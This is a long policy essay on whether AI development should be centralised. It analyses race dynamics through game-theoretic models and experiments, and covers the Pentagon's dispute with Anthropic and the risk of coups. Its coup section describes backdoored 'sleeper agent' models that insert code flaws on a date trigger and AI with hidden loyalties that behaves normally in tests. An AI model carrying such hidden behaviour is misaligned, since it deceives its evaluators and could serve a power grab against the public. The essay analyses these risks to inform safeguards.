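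K3.1 Pro also shows how the baseline for marginal risk rises. DeepSeek's model, which is also open, had already scored higher, so on this test K3.1 Pro added little or no marginal risk. But K3 had scored only 33.3 per cent in July, and by October two open models scored above 80 per cent. Each company could cite the other's model to argue that its own release made little difference.

### Decentralisation within enforceable limits

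Several advocates of decentralisation accept that some limits must apply to everybody. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs". Tse and colleagues propose full release for models with acceptable risks, staged or restricted release for more dangerous ones, and no release for models that cross a red line. They want developers to assess what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners, then more widely through its own servers, and finally as downloadable weights. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but it was voluntary, and Z.AI could skip it next time.

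If liability rules proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new authorisation every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt their own army. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, a 90 per cent cut would return a developer to the compute it had about 20 months earlier. This is a lot of central power for a supporter of decentralisation to propose, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

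The Cosmos Institute essay offers a less drastic model, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared water for nearly a thousand years. Local associations divide it up, and a tribunal above them settles disputes between communities. Similarly, doctors' organisations could decide how to use AI in medicine, and insurers could charge more for unsafe practices. Governments would handle the few problems that local bodies cannot, such as dangerous capabilities and the security of frontier models. The essay admits that this would not increase the number of frontier developers.

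Limits on open models would also have to work across borders. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American rule could not stop their developers from publishing the weights or people elsewhere from sharing them. The United States and China would need to agree on which capabilities nobody may release. Such an agreement would be narrower than a treaty on who may build AGI, and violations would be easier to notice because releases are public. But people would already have copied the model by then, so inspectors would have to test it before its release.

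## Does competition make AI development more dangerous?

The safety argument for a single project assumes that companies competing to build AI work faster and less carefully than one organisation would. The pressure to do so, known as race dynamics, exists because companies expect whoever succeeds first to gain the most. Amodei wants to relieve this pressure with rules that bind every company, while other writers think competition can also make AI safer.

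Nobody can rerun the past few years with fewer companies to see whether those companies would have been more careful. Most of the evidence therefore comes from mathematical models, which show what follows if companies have certain incentives, and from a few experiments in which people play a simplified race.

### Why a team might cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later papers still build on. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

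The model also includes enmity, *e*, which is how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

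*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), reaching zero when μ equals *en* and staying there because safety cannot go above 1. The risk rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. The risk falls as μ grows because reducing safety then gives a team less of an advantage.

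If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader is therefore less careful when the race is close.

With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
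| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The table shows that the risk depends on more than the number of teams. With full information, halving the enmity between five teams lowers the risk about as much as removing three of them. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows μ or *e* for real companies.

Sharing the winnings can lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give away a share τ of the profits if it wins. If the teams consider the recipients *w* times as bad as a disaster, effective enmity becomes *e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*). Giving away half the profits, with *w* at 0.4, would reduce enmity from 1 to 0.625. For two teams with full information, the risk would fall from 67 to 49 per cent. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in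 AGI companies worldwide could have a similar effect if competitors owned shares in each other. However, the promise has to be credible, and a company that wins this race might be powerful enough to break it.

The model also contains an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take large risks. When μ is large, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

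### Dividing the same resources among more companies

A merger could affect safety spending as well as the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. If more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

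In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

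A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose five equal firms each value winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −400, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whether or not one of them drops out. A firm that races has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so it expects 14 from the prize and −120 from the catastrophe, or −106 in total. A firm that drops out expects −120. Each firm therefore races, although all five would be better off if none did, since each would then get 0. This would also explain why an executive might sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation and continue to build it.

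In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, firms in a market with few competitors may use some of the extra resources to improve safety, so limiting compute there could reduce safety. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain.

In this model, adding a competitor can also make AI development safer if the competitor is careful. A public project that put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more cautious. A company that convincingly commits to moving slowly could have the same effect, because its rivals would have less reason to hurry.

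### When two companies would slow down by themselves

The models so far have each company choose once, but real companies watch each other for years and can change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

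A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard *h*, and find three cases:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up a permanent joint slowdown from a tie at the threshold.
- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
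- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

These limits come from comparing the danger a firm avoids with the growth it gives up. If two firms slow down together from speed 1 to speed *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival does not slow down.

In the middle case, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That 1.5 per cent difference is enough to keep both firms racing. A credible assurance that the other firm will slow down could get both to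 pace without any fine.

Secrecy makes such an assurance harder to give. If a firm can hide its newest model for a time *L* before releasing it, it can secretly build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, the firms can keep pacing only if this delay is short enough, but when it is severe, they can do so however long the delay is. This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who could tell other companies about a hidden acceleration before its results reached the market.

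Information helps here but made things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the two models are about different kinds of information. In their model, teams race only once, and a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Here, each firm repeatedly sees what its rivals do, so it can reward restraint and respond to cheating.

A third model is more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players choose when to deploy AGI, and all of them bear the risk of catastrophe. That risk cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters no one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses makes the world safer for a while. A company's restraint would do the same if it had a clear lead, but it would help much less if rivals were about to release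 something equally dangerous.

### Gan's calculation of 18 months against 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the harm from racing. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three companies divide their compute between customers, safety research and capabilities research. Each puts a fixed 5 per cent of its compute into safety and chooses how much to put into capabilities. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the future profits of all three.

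Delay makes the companies safer because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan measures the benefit by the "value of a month", *V*, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A racing company slows down only until

*V* = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much an early arrival helps a company win. With three companies, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to 8.25 per cent a month.

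The first term, *N* × *r*, arises because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second comes from the prize, which each company can win from the others by arriving early. If a common rule sets the same pace for everyone, nobody gains a lead and the companies together count the whole danger. They then slow down until *V* = *r*, or 0.25 per cent. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety for each month of delay.

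| Situation | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, and speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
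| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The figures for three racing companies are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgement. Gan then set κ so that the companies would spend the assumed 50 per cent on capabilities. The model calculates how far a common rule would change these figures. Gan describes the whole exercise as an illustrative scenario.

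Other inputs change the results a good deal. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance were below about 12 per cent, no value of κ would make the companies race at the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below that threshold, at 5 to 10 per cent, although they are not specifically about a race at full speed.

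The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. In the main scenario, a year of safety research reduces all later danger by almost two-thirds. If companies learned nothing from safety research, they would not slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule, because delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. Someone who thinks researchers can learn about superintelligence only by building it should expect a much smaller benefit from delay.

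The common rule is also extreme, since companies would spend less than a thousandth of their compute on making AI more capable. They would finish within six years only because, in the model, total compute doubles every six months and so grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a year is longer than the delays Lifland's model predicts for the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to require.

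The most useful result for the dispute about centralisation may be that with a single company (*N* = 1), the formula reduces to *V* = *r*, the same as under a common rule. In this model, merging all the competitors therefore ends the race as effectively as regulating them all. A partial merger is much less effective, since going from three companies to two still leaves a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe.

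One company's restraint does not achieve much either. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would reduce their spending on capabilities only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from binding everyone. This is a reason not to expect much from a delay like Anthropic's unless others follow.

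Complete openness would also end the race. If every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a company win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others and add to the danger from all of them, so each would have to consider the total danger. The companies would therefore choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

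This gives Konwinski and other supporters of open science an argument they rarely make, but companies are much less open in practice than the argument assumes. A company that publishes a few months late has a head start for those months, and it may keep its best ideas secret. Gan also leaves out foreign companies, which could use the published findings. The result concerns research findings, and Gan does not account for criminals who misuse a released AI model.

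### More projects, more chances of one bad system

Competition could be dangerous even if nobody hurried. Each project might build an AI that its developers cannot control, and a single such system might be enough for a catastrophe. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) considered an extreme case in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI.

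If each of *n* projects has an independent chance *p* of building an uncontrollable system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance is 5 per cent with one project and 22.6 per cent with five. For the five together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to reduce its risk to about 1 per cent.

However, the projects are unlikely to fail independently. Frontier companies use similar methods and hire from each other, so a flaw in a common training method could affect them all. If every failure came from a flaw that all five projects shared, five would be no more dangerous than one. If about half of each project's 5 per cent risk came from a shared flaw, the chance that at least one failed would be 14.4 per cent.

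The risk may also depend on the number of systems built rather than the number of projects. A merged organisation would train many systems, and each could go wrong. If it built five, each with an independent 5 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would again be 22.6 per cent. A merger helps only if the merged organisation builds fewer dangerous systems or checks each one more thoroughly.

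The result depends even more on whether good systems can contain a bad one. The following table gives the chance of catastrophe under different assumptions, again with a 5 per cent risk for each project:

| What causes a catastrophe | One project | Five independent projects | Five projects, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad system is enough | 5% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| Others can contain one bad system, but not two | 5% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
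| One good system can protect everyone | 5% | 0.00003% | 2.5% |

A single project is the safest choice in the first row but the most dangerous in the other two, because there is no other system to contain its failure. The argument for fewer projects therefore also depends on the claim that attack is easier than defence.

As with open models, that claim is more convincing for engineered diseases than for hacking. A bad AI might also gain control by threatening a small number of people, without defeating every other system. Having several projects may therefore be safer than having fewer while AI can do only limited damage, but more dangerous once a single system could build a weapon that nobody can stop.

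### Can rivals race to the top?

The race models mostly treat safety as a competitive disadvantage. Forethought points out that competition can also give companies reasons to be safer. They can look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. They can also sell safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. Amodei's stories about recruits who choose Anthropic for its safety practices describe a similar pressure in the job market.

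Customers have a selfish reason to care about alignment. Someone who buys ethically made clothes mainly helps other people, but a business that uses an AI agent suffers directly if the agent ignores instructions or deletes company files. Competition should therefore reduce failures that are common and easy to see.

Competition is much less likely to prevent a rare catastrophe. Customers cannot see whether a model would behave differently once it had a chance to seize power, and most of the damage would fall on people who never bought the model. Very few people could judge a technical argument that one company's AI was safe and another's was not. An independent evaluator could judge it for customers, but would need the access that companies now give voluntarily.

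When several companies develop AI, there are also several attempts to solve alignment. If one company found convincing evidence that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, the others would find it harder to ignore the problem. If one showed that a safe method was also profitable, its competitors would lose their strongest argument for not using it. But these benefits depend on companies sharing what they learn, and a company with a valuable method has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

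Gan's model suggests that better safety work would only partly offset the race for speed. If every company had to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but the companies would feel safer and raise their spending on capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

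AI developers can therefore compete to improve safety methods while also racing to go faster. OpenAI's account of losing ground during its September pause fits this.

### Experiments with race games

People do not always behave as game theory predicts, so researchers have run AI race games with human players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who each played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

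The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could lose everything, and the chance of this depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 each in the least risky version, but only 27 and 7 in the two riskier versions. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, so each player is tempted to make one.

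Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who liked risk in a separate test would choose Unsafe more often, but the results did not confirm this either.

The findings about racing came from a later search through the data. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. When the race was level and a player had last chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks than those ahead, but this result was weaker. After two Safe moves, it was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

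The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made players act less safely. They might have chosen Unsafe anyway, because it earned them more in every round. An Unsafe choice could also ruin only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the race. The most useful finding is the copying of a rival's last move, because it matches what Fudenberg and Koh's model requires for both racing and mutual restraint.

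*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of competitors from two to five, but its players were AI language models. Across the seven models tested, unsafe choices did not rise steadily as the group grew, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some models could repeat the rules correctly but made mistakes about who was ahead, and relabelling the answers could change what a model chose. The results are weak evidence about how companies behave, and are mainly a reason not to use AI players as a cheap substitute for people.

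### What the models and games cannot show

None of this work measures how much danger competition adds in the real AI industry. That would require knowing how dangerous each month of development is, how much a company gains by arriving first, and how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The models assume these numbers, and the experiments replace them with points in a game.

Most of the models also assume that companies agree about the danger, but real executives disagree. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, one company may believe the hazard is high enough to make pacing worthwhile, and another that it is low enough to justify racing. Better monitoring would not stop the second company, which would keep going even with perfect information about its rival. A single optimistic company could therefore cause an agreement between companies to fail, which is an argument for a legal limit that does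 not depend on what each company believes.

The models simplify centralised development even more than they simplify competition. In Gan's model, the single company has no rivals and weighs the whole risk to its own profits. In a real centralised project, teams would compete for compute and promotion, and Forethought expects that some racing could continue between them. The project's leaders might also want to finish before an election or before China.

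This last motive could undo much of the benefit. An American project trying to beat a Chinese one would still be in a race between at least two competitors. If both responded to incentives as companies do in Gan's model, the relevant figure would be the 53 per cent for two racing companies. Reaching the 5.8 per cent would require an agreement between the two governments.

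## Would centralising let a small group seize power?

A single developer is safer in Gan's model because it has no rivals to race against. But the people running it might use its AI to take control of a country, since there would be nobody to restrain them. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson see this risk as the main reason not to centralise.

### How a merger would concentrate power

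If the US government merged the five largest American developers, the new project would hold all their chips, staff and research, and no other Western organisation would have anything comparable. At present, a researcher at one company can examine a rival's model for signs of wrongdoing and has a commercial reason to publish any they find. After the merger, almost everyone with the skills to do this would work for the project. Customers could also no longer leave a developer whose AI quietly favoured its owner.

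Everyone else would probably get worse AI as well. Competing companies try to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, while a monopoly can keep its best models for itself without losing customers. If capability doubled every three months, a project that held back its models for a year would be using AI sixteen times as capable as anything it sold. The businesses, newspapers, courts and opposition parties that might resist the project would be using the weaker models.

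The project and the government would also grow closer. A president can pay far more attention to one project than to each of five. The project could draw on the state's money, intelligence and legal powers, and officials would come to rely on its AI. Neither would then be in a good position to check the other.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that merging the companies would add less to this danger if power were going to become very concentrated anyway. Even so, Forethought's own proposal for an international project describes concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage compared with regulated private companies.

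### Forethought's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", but they hold this view loosely. They are more confident that the answer is very unclear, and they caution readers against being sure that centralising would be good.

They reason that a merger would add a great deal of concentrated power and do little about the other dangers. Regulation could restrain racing between Western companies, and the government could help several companies guard their models against theft. They also list ways in which they might be wrong:

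- One project might be able to protect its models when several could not.
- Regulators might fail to control racing between companies.
- China might not speed up in response to a merger, which would leave the United States with a bigger lead.
- Someone might design reliable safeguards for a single project.
- A good single project might be politically easier to achieve than well-regulated competition.
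- AI takeover, or the spread of extremely destructive weapons, might be likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
- Centralisation might be inevitable, in which case people should work on making it go well.

Whether centralising is worth the risk depends heavily on how likely AI takeover is. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover and permanent dictatorship are equally bad, and that a merger cuts the chance of takeover by a quarter but raises the chance of dictatorship from 2 to 5 per cent. The merger then adds 3 percentage points of risk. It removes 2 points if the chance of takeover starts at 8 per cent, and 10 points if it starts at 40 per cent. The break-even point is 12 per cent. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of takeover below 10 per cent, which is under that point, but they say they have not modelled the trade-off.

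They also think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. An accountable single project could be better than badly regulated competition. But running one project and regulating several both depend on the US government doing a good job, and a government that failed to regulate five companies would probably struggle to run one project well. This weakens the argument that the state should take over AI because it has failed to regulate AI companies.

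### Three routes to a coup

Past coup leaders needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, so a coup could fail if enough of them refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three ways a small group could exploit this.

A head of state could openly fill the armed forces and the civil service with AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. If a single project supplied all of the government's AI, the leader could control every system with the cooperation of only that project's managers. With several suppliers, a company that refused could warn the public, but the leader could still buy from one that agreed.

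The loyalty could also be secret. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally in tests and serve a particular person once a coup begins. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that developers can train a model to hide behaviour like this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A model that helps train its successors might pass a hidden loyalty on to them.

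A single project would make it easier for insiders to conceal a plot to seize power, because fewer independent experts could look for it, and a successful plot would affect every AI system the government used. With several projects, more insiders might try, but each project would control only part of the government's AI, and its competitors would have a reason to expose a plot. Controlling part of the government's AI might still be enough, since small forces have carried out coups while larger ones stood aside.

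Finally, a group could gain power through exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign. A single project could keep such abilities to itself because it would have no competitors with the same abilities and no commercial pressure to sell them. Several projects would normally have similar abilities and could help defend against each other. However, one company might still pull far ahead if AI automated its research, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have systems much more powerful than their products. The risk from exclusive access therefore depends more on the size of the leader's advantage than on the number of developers.

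Forethought suggests limiting that advantage directly. Governments could require the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements) of its best one. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, competitors would be about a year behind. A year's lead may be small enough in normal times, but it would be very long during rapid AI self-improvement.

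### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A leader will find it harder to build a loyal AI workforce if AI suppliers can refuse a government's demands. In 2026, Anthropic tried to refuse a demand from the US defence department, which wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

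Anthropic had been a willing supplier until then. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. The company accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, but it considered AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons and believed domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon thought Anthropic was trying to make military policy. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", Common Dreams reported.

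The dispute then went through the courts:

- March: Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security under two different laws. The company also faced a government-wide ban from Trump and an order from Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing business with it.
- June: The Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
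- 27 August: Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.
- 25 September: An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).
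- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.

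The judges disagreed about what risk Anthropic posed to the government. The majority in Washington accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

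At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the government distrusted the company, it could simply stop buying from it. The government's lawyer replied that it had needed to act quickly and that Anthropic might add "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon changed suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on the migration on 11 September. The department's chief technology officer said that month that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had already moved. Anthropic could refuse, explain its reasons in public and sue, but it could not stop the government from getting AI elsewhere. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The switch shows that the department could find replacements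 within months, but it does not prove that the new suppliers accept the two uses Anthropic rejected.

Having several AI companies is better for exposing government abuse than for preventing it, because a single company that refuses an order can alert the public, but the government may get what it wants from any company that agrees. If each of four companies had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, at least one would refuse 94 per cent of the time, but all four would refuse only 6 per cent.

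A single private developer would have had a real veto, because the Pentagon could not have replaced it. That would also have given its chief executive the power over the state that Aschenbrenner fears. In a government-owned project, staff could still object, but they would probably have to do so in secret and without a company's money and lawyers.

In June, Trump also issued a memo that forbids suppliers to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes a model during an operation. It would also make it illegal for a supplier to switch off a model that a president was using to stay in power.

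### Arguments for accepting concentrated power

Competition between companies does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a few private companies could become enormously powerful without merging. In this scenario, governments want economic growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because their technology matters to national security, they then become partners of the security services. Eventually, they can hurt a country or company they dislike by cutting off its AI.

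Carvalho, an Oxford economist, presents this as an unlikely worst case. It depends on competitors struggling to catch up with the leaders. But parts of it already look familiar. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that contract records, which The Intercept obtained by suing, show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In June 2026, developers in India lost access to two Anthropic models overnight, although this was because the US government had ordered the company to suspend them.

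Carvalho also expects leaders to share less with the public once neither the economy nor the army needs many people. That pressure would exist whether there were one developer or five. His argument implies that a merger would matter somewhat less than Hadshar and Davidson suggest, but it doesn't strengthen the case for one. One of his main remedies is competition policy, which a merger would defeat.

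Some people think concentrated power is necessary to keep very destructive technology from spreading. Superintelligent AI might make it easy to design weapons that nobody can defend against. One possible example is mirror bacteria. They would be made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. If anyone with such an AI could make a weapon like this, somebody would have to control access to the AI.

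The alternatives all have weaknesses. Defences would have to work against every weapon of this kind, and people would need time to install them. Deterrence can work between a few governments, but not among thousands of groups, some of which want to use the weapons. Controls on materials might require inspecting almost every biology laboratory in the world, and controlling the AI might be easier than that.

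If such weapons are likely, that is a convincing reason to limit who has the strongest AI, but a weaker reason to have only one project. A few closely regulated developers could also withhold dangerous models from the public, and inspectors could enforce the limits without owning a superintelligence. But the inspectors might fail to catch a developer whose AI was much better than theirs. In that case the enforcing authority would need frontier AI too, and its leaders would need strong checks on their power.

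### Could safeguards restrain a powerful project?

In Forethought's design, a single project would only pre-train and test models, and private companies would adapt and sell them. This would keep the safety benefits of one project while giving it less power. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying, because it would not sell anything to the public.

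A centralised project that shared its model weights with companies would still have the strongest models before anyone else, along with AI agents that could do research. Its leaders would therefore have what they needed for a coup based on exclusive access. A hidden loyalty introduced in pre-training could also spread into every company's products. Companies that received the weights could look for it, so the project would face more outside scrutiny than a fully closed one. But they would depend on the project to supply models quickly and on equal terms, so the project could punish a company that criticised it.

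Forethought also suggests restricting the project's right to make money, advertise, lobby or invest in the media. Investigators could trace forbidden spending fairly easily. These rules would slow a gradual build-up of influence, but people planning a coup would already be willing to break the law.

Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties and publish what the project's AI can do. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed civilian board would have some of the necessary access, but she wants it to rule only on technical safety. To guard against a coup, auditors would also need to know whose orders the AI follows and who can change its instructions. Ordinary AI laws may not entitle them to this information. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

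The project could also divide control, as in Forethought's plan to give every founding country access to kill switches and part of the encrypted weights. This works best if a plotter has to win over each keyholder separately. Suppose a plotter needs six of nine keyholders and has an independent 20 per cent chance of winning over each. The plotter's chance of success is then about 0.3 per cent, but it rises to 20 per cent if one hack or one kind of threat would work on all nine. Nine keyholders who use the same security software, or who all depend on the project's AI for advice, could therefore offer far less protection than nine independent ones.

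Hadshar and Davidson have found no convincing explanation of what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. They trust competition more because a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. A monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it to, and a government could reverse that policy.

Some checks would be harder to ignore than others. A project's managers could disobey a board that ordered them to stop. But if the project's chips needed new permission every week, as Buterin proposes for emergencies, the people who give permission could stop the project by withholding it, as long as the project could not replace the chips or remove the locks on them. Congress, the courts and the auditors would also need AI nearly as capable as the project's own, from a source the project did not control. Otherwise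 they would need the project's help to investigate it. Governments would have to arrange all this before the project became powerful, because its leaders could block these measures afterwards.

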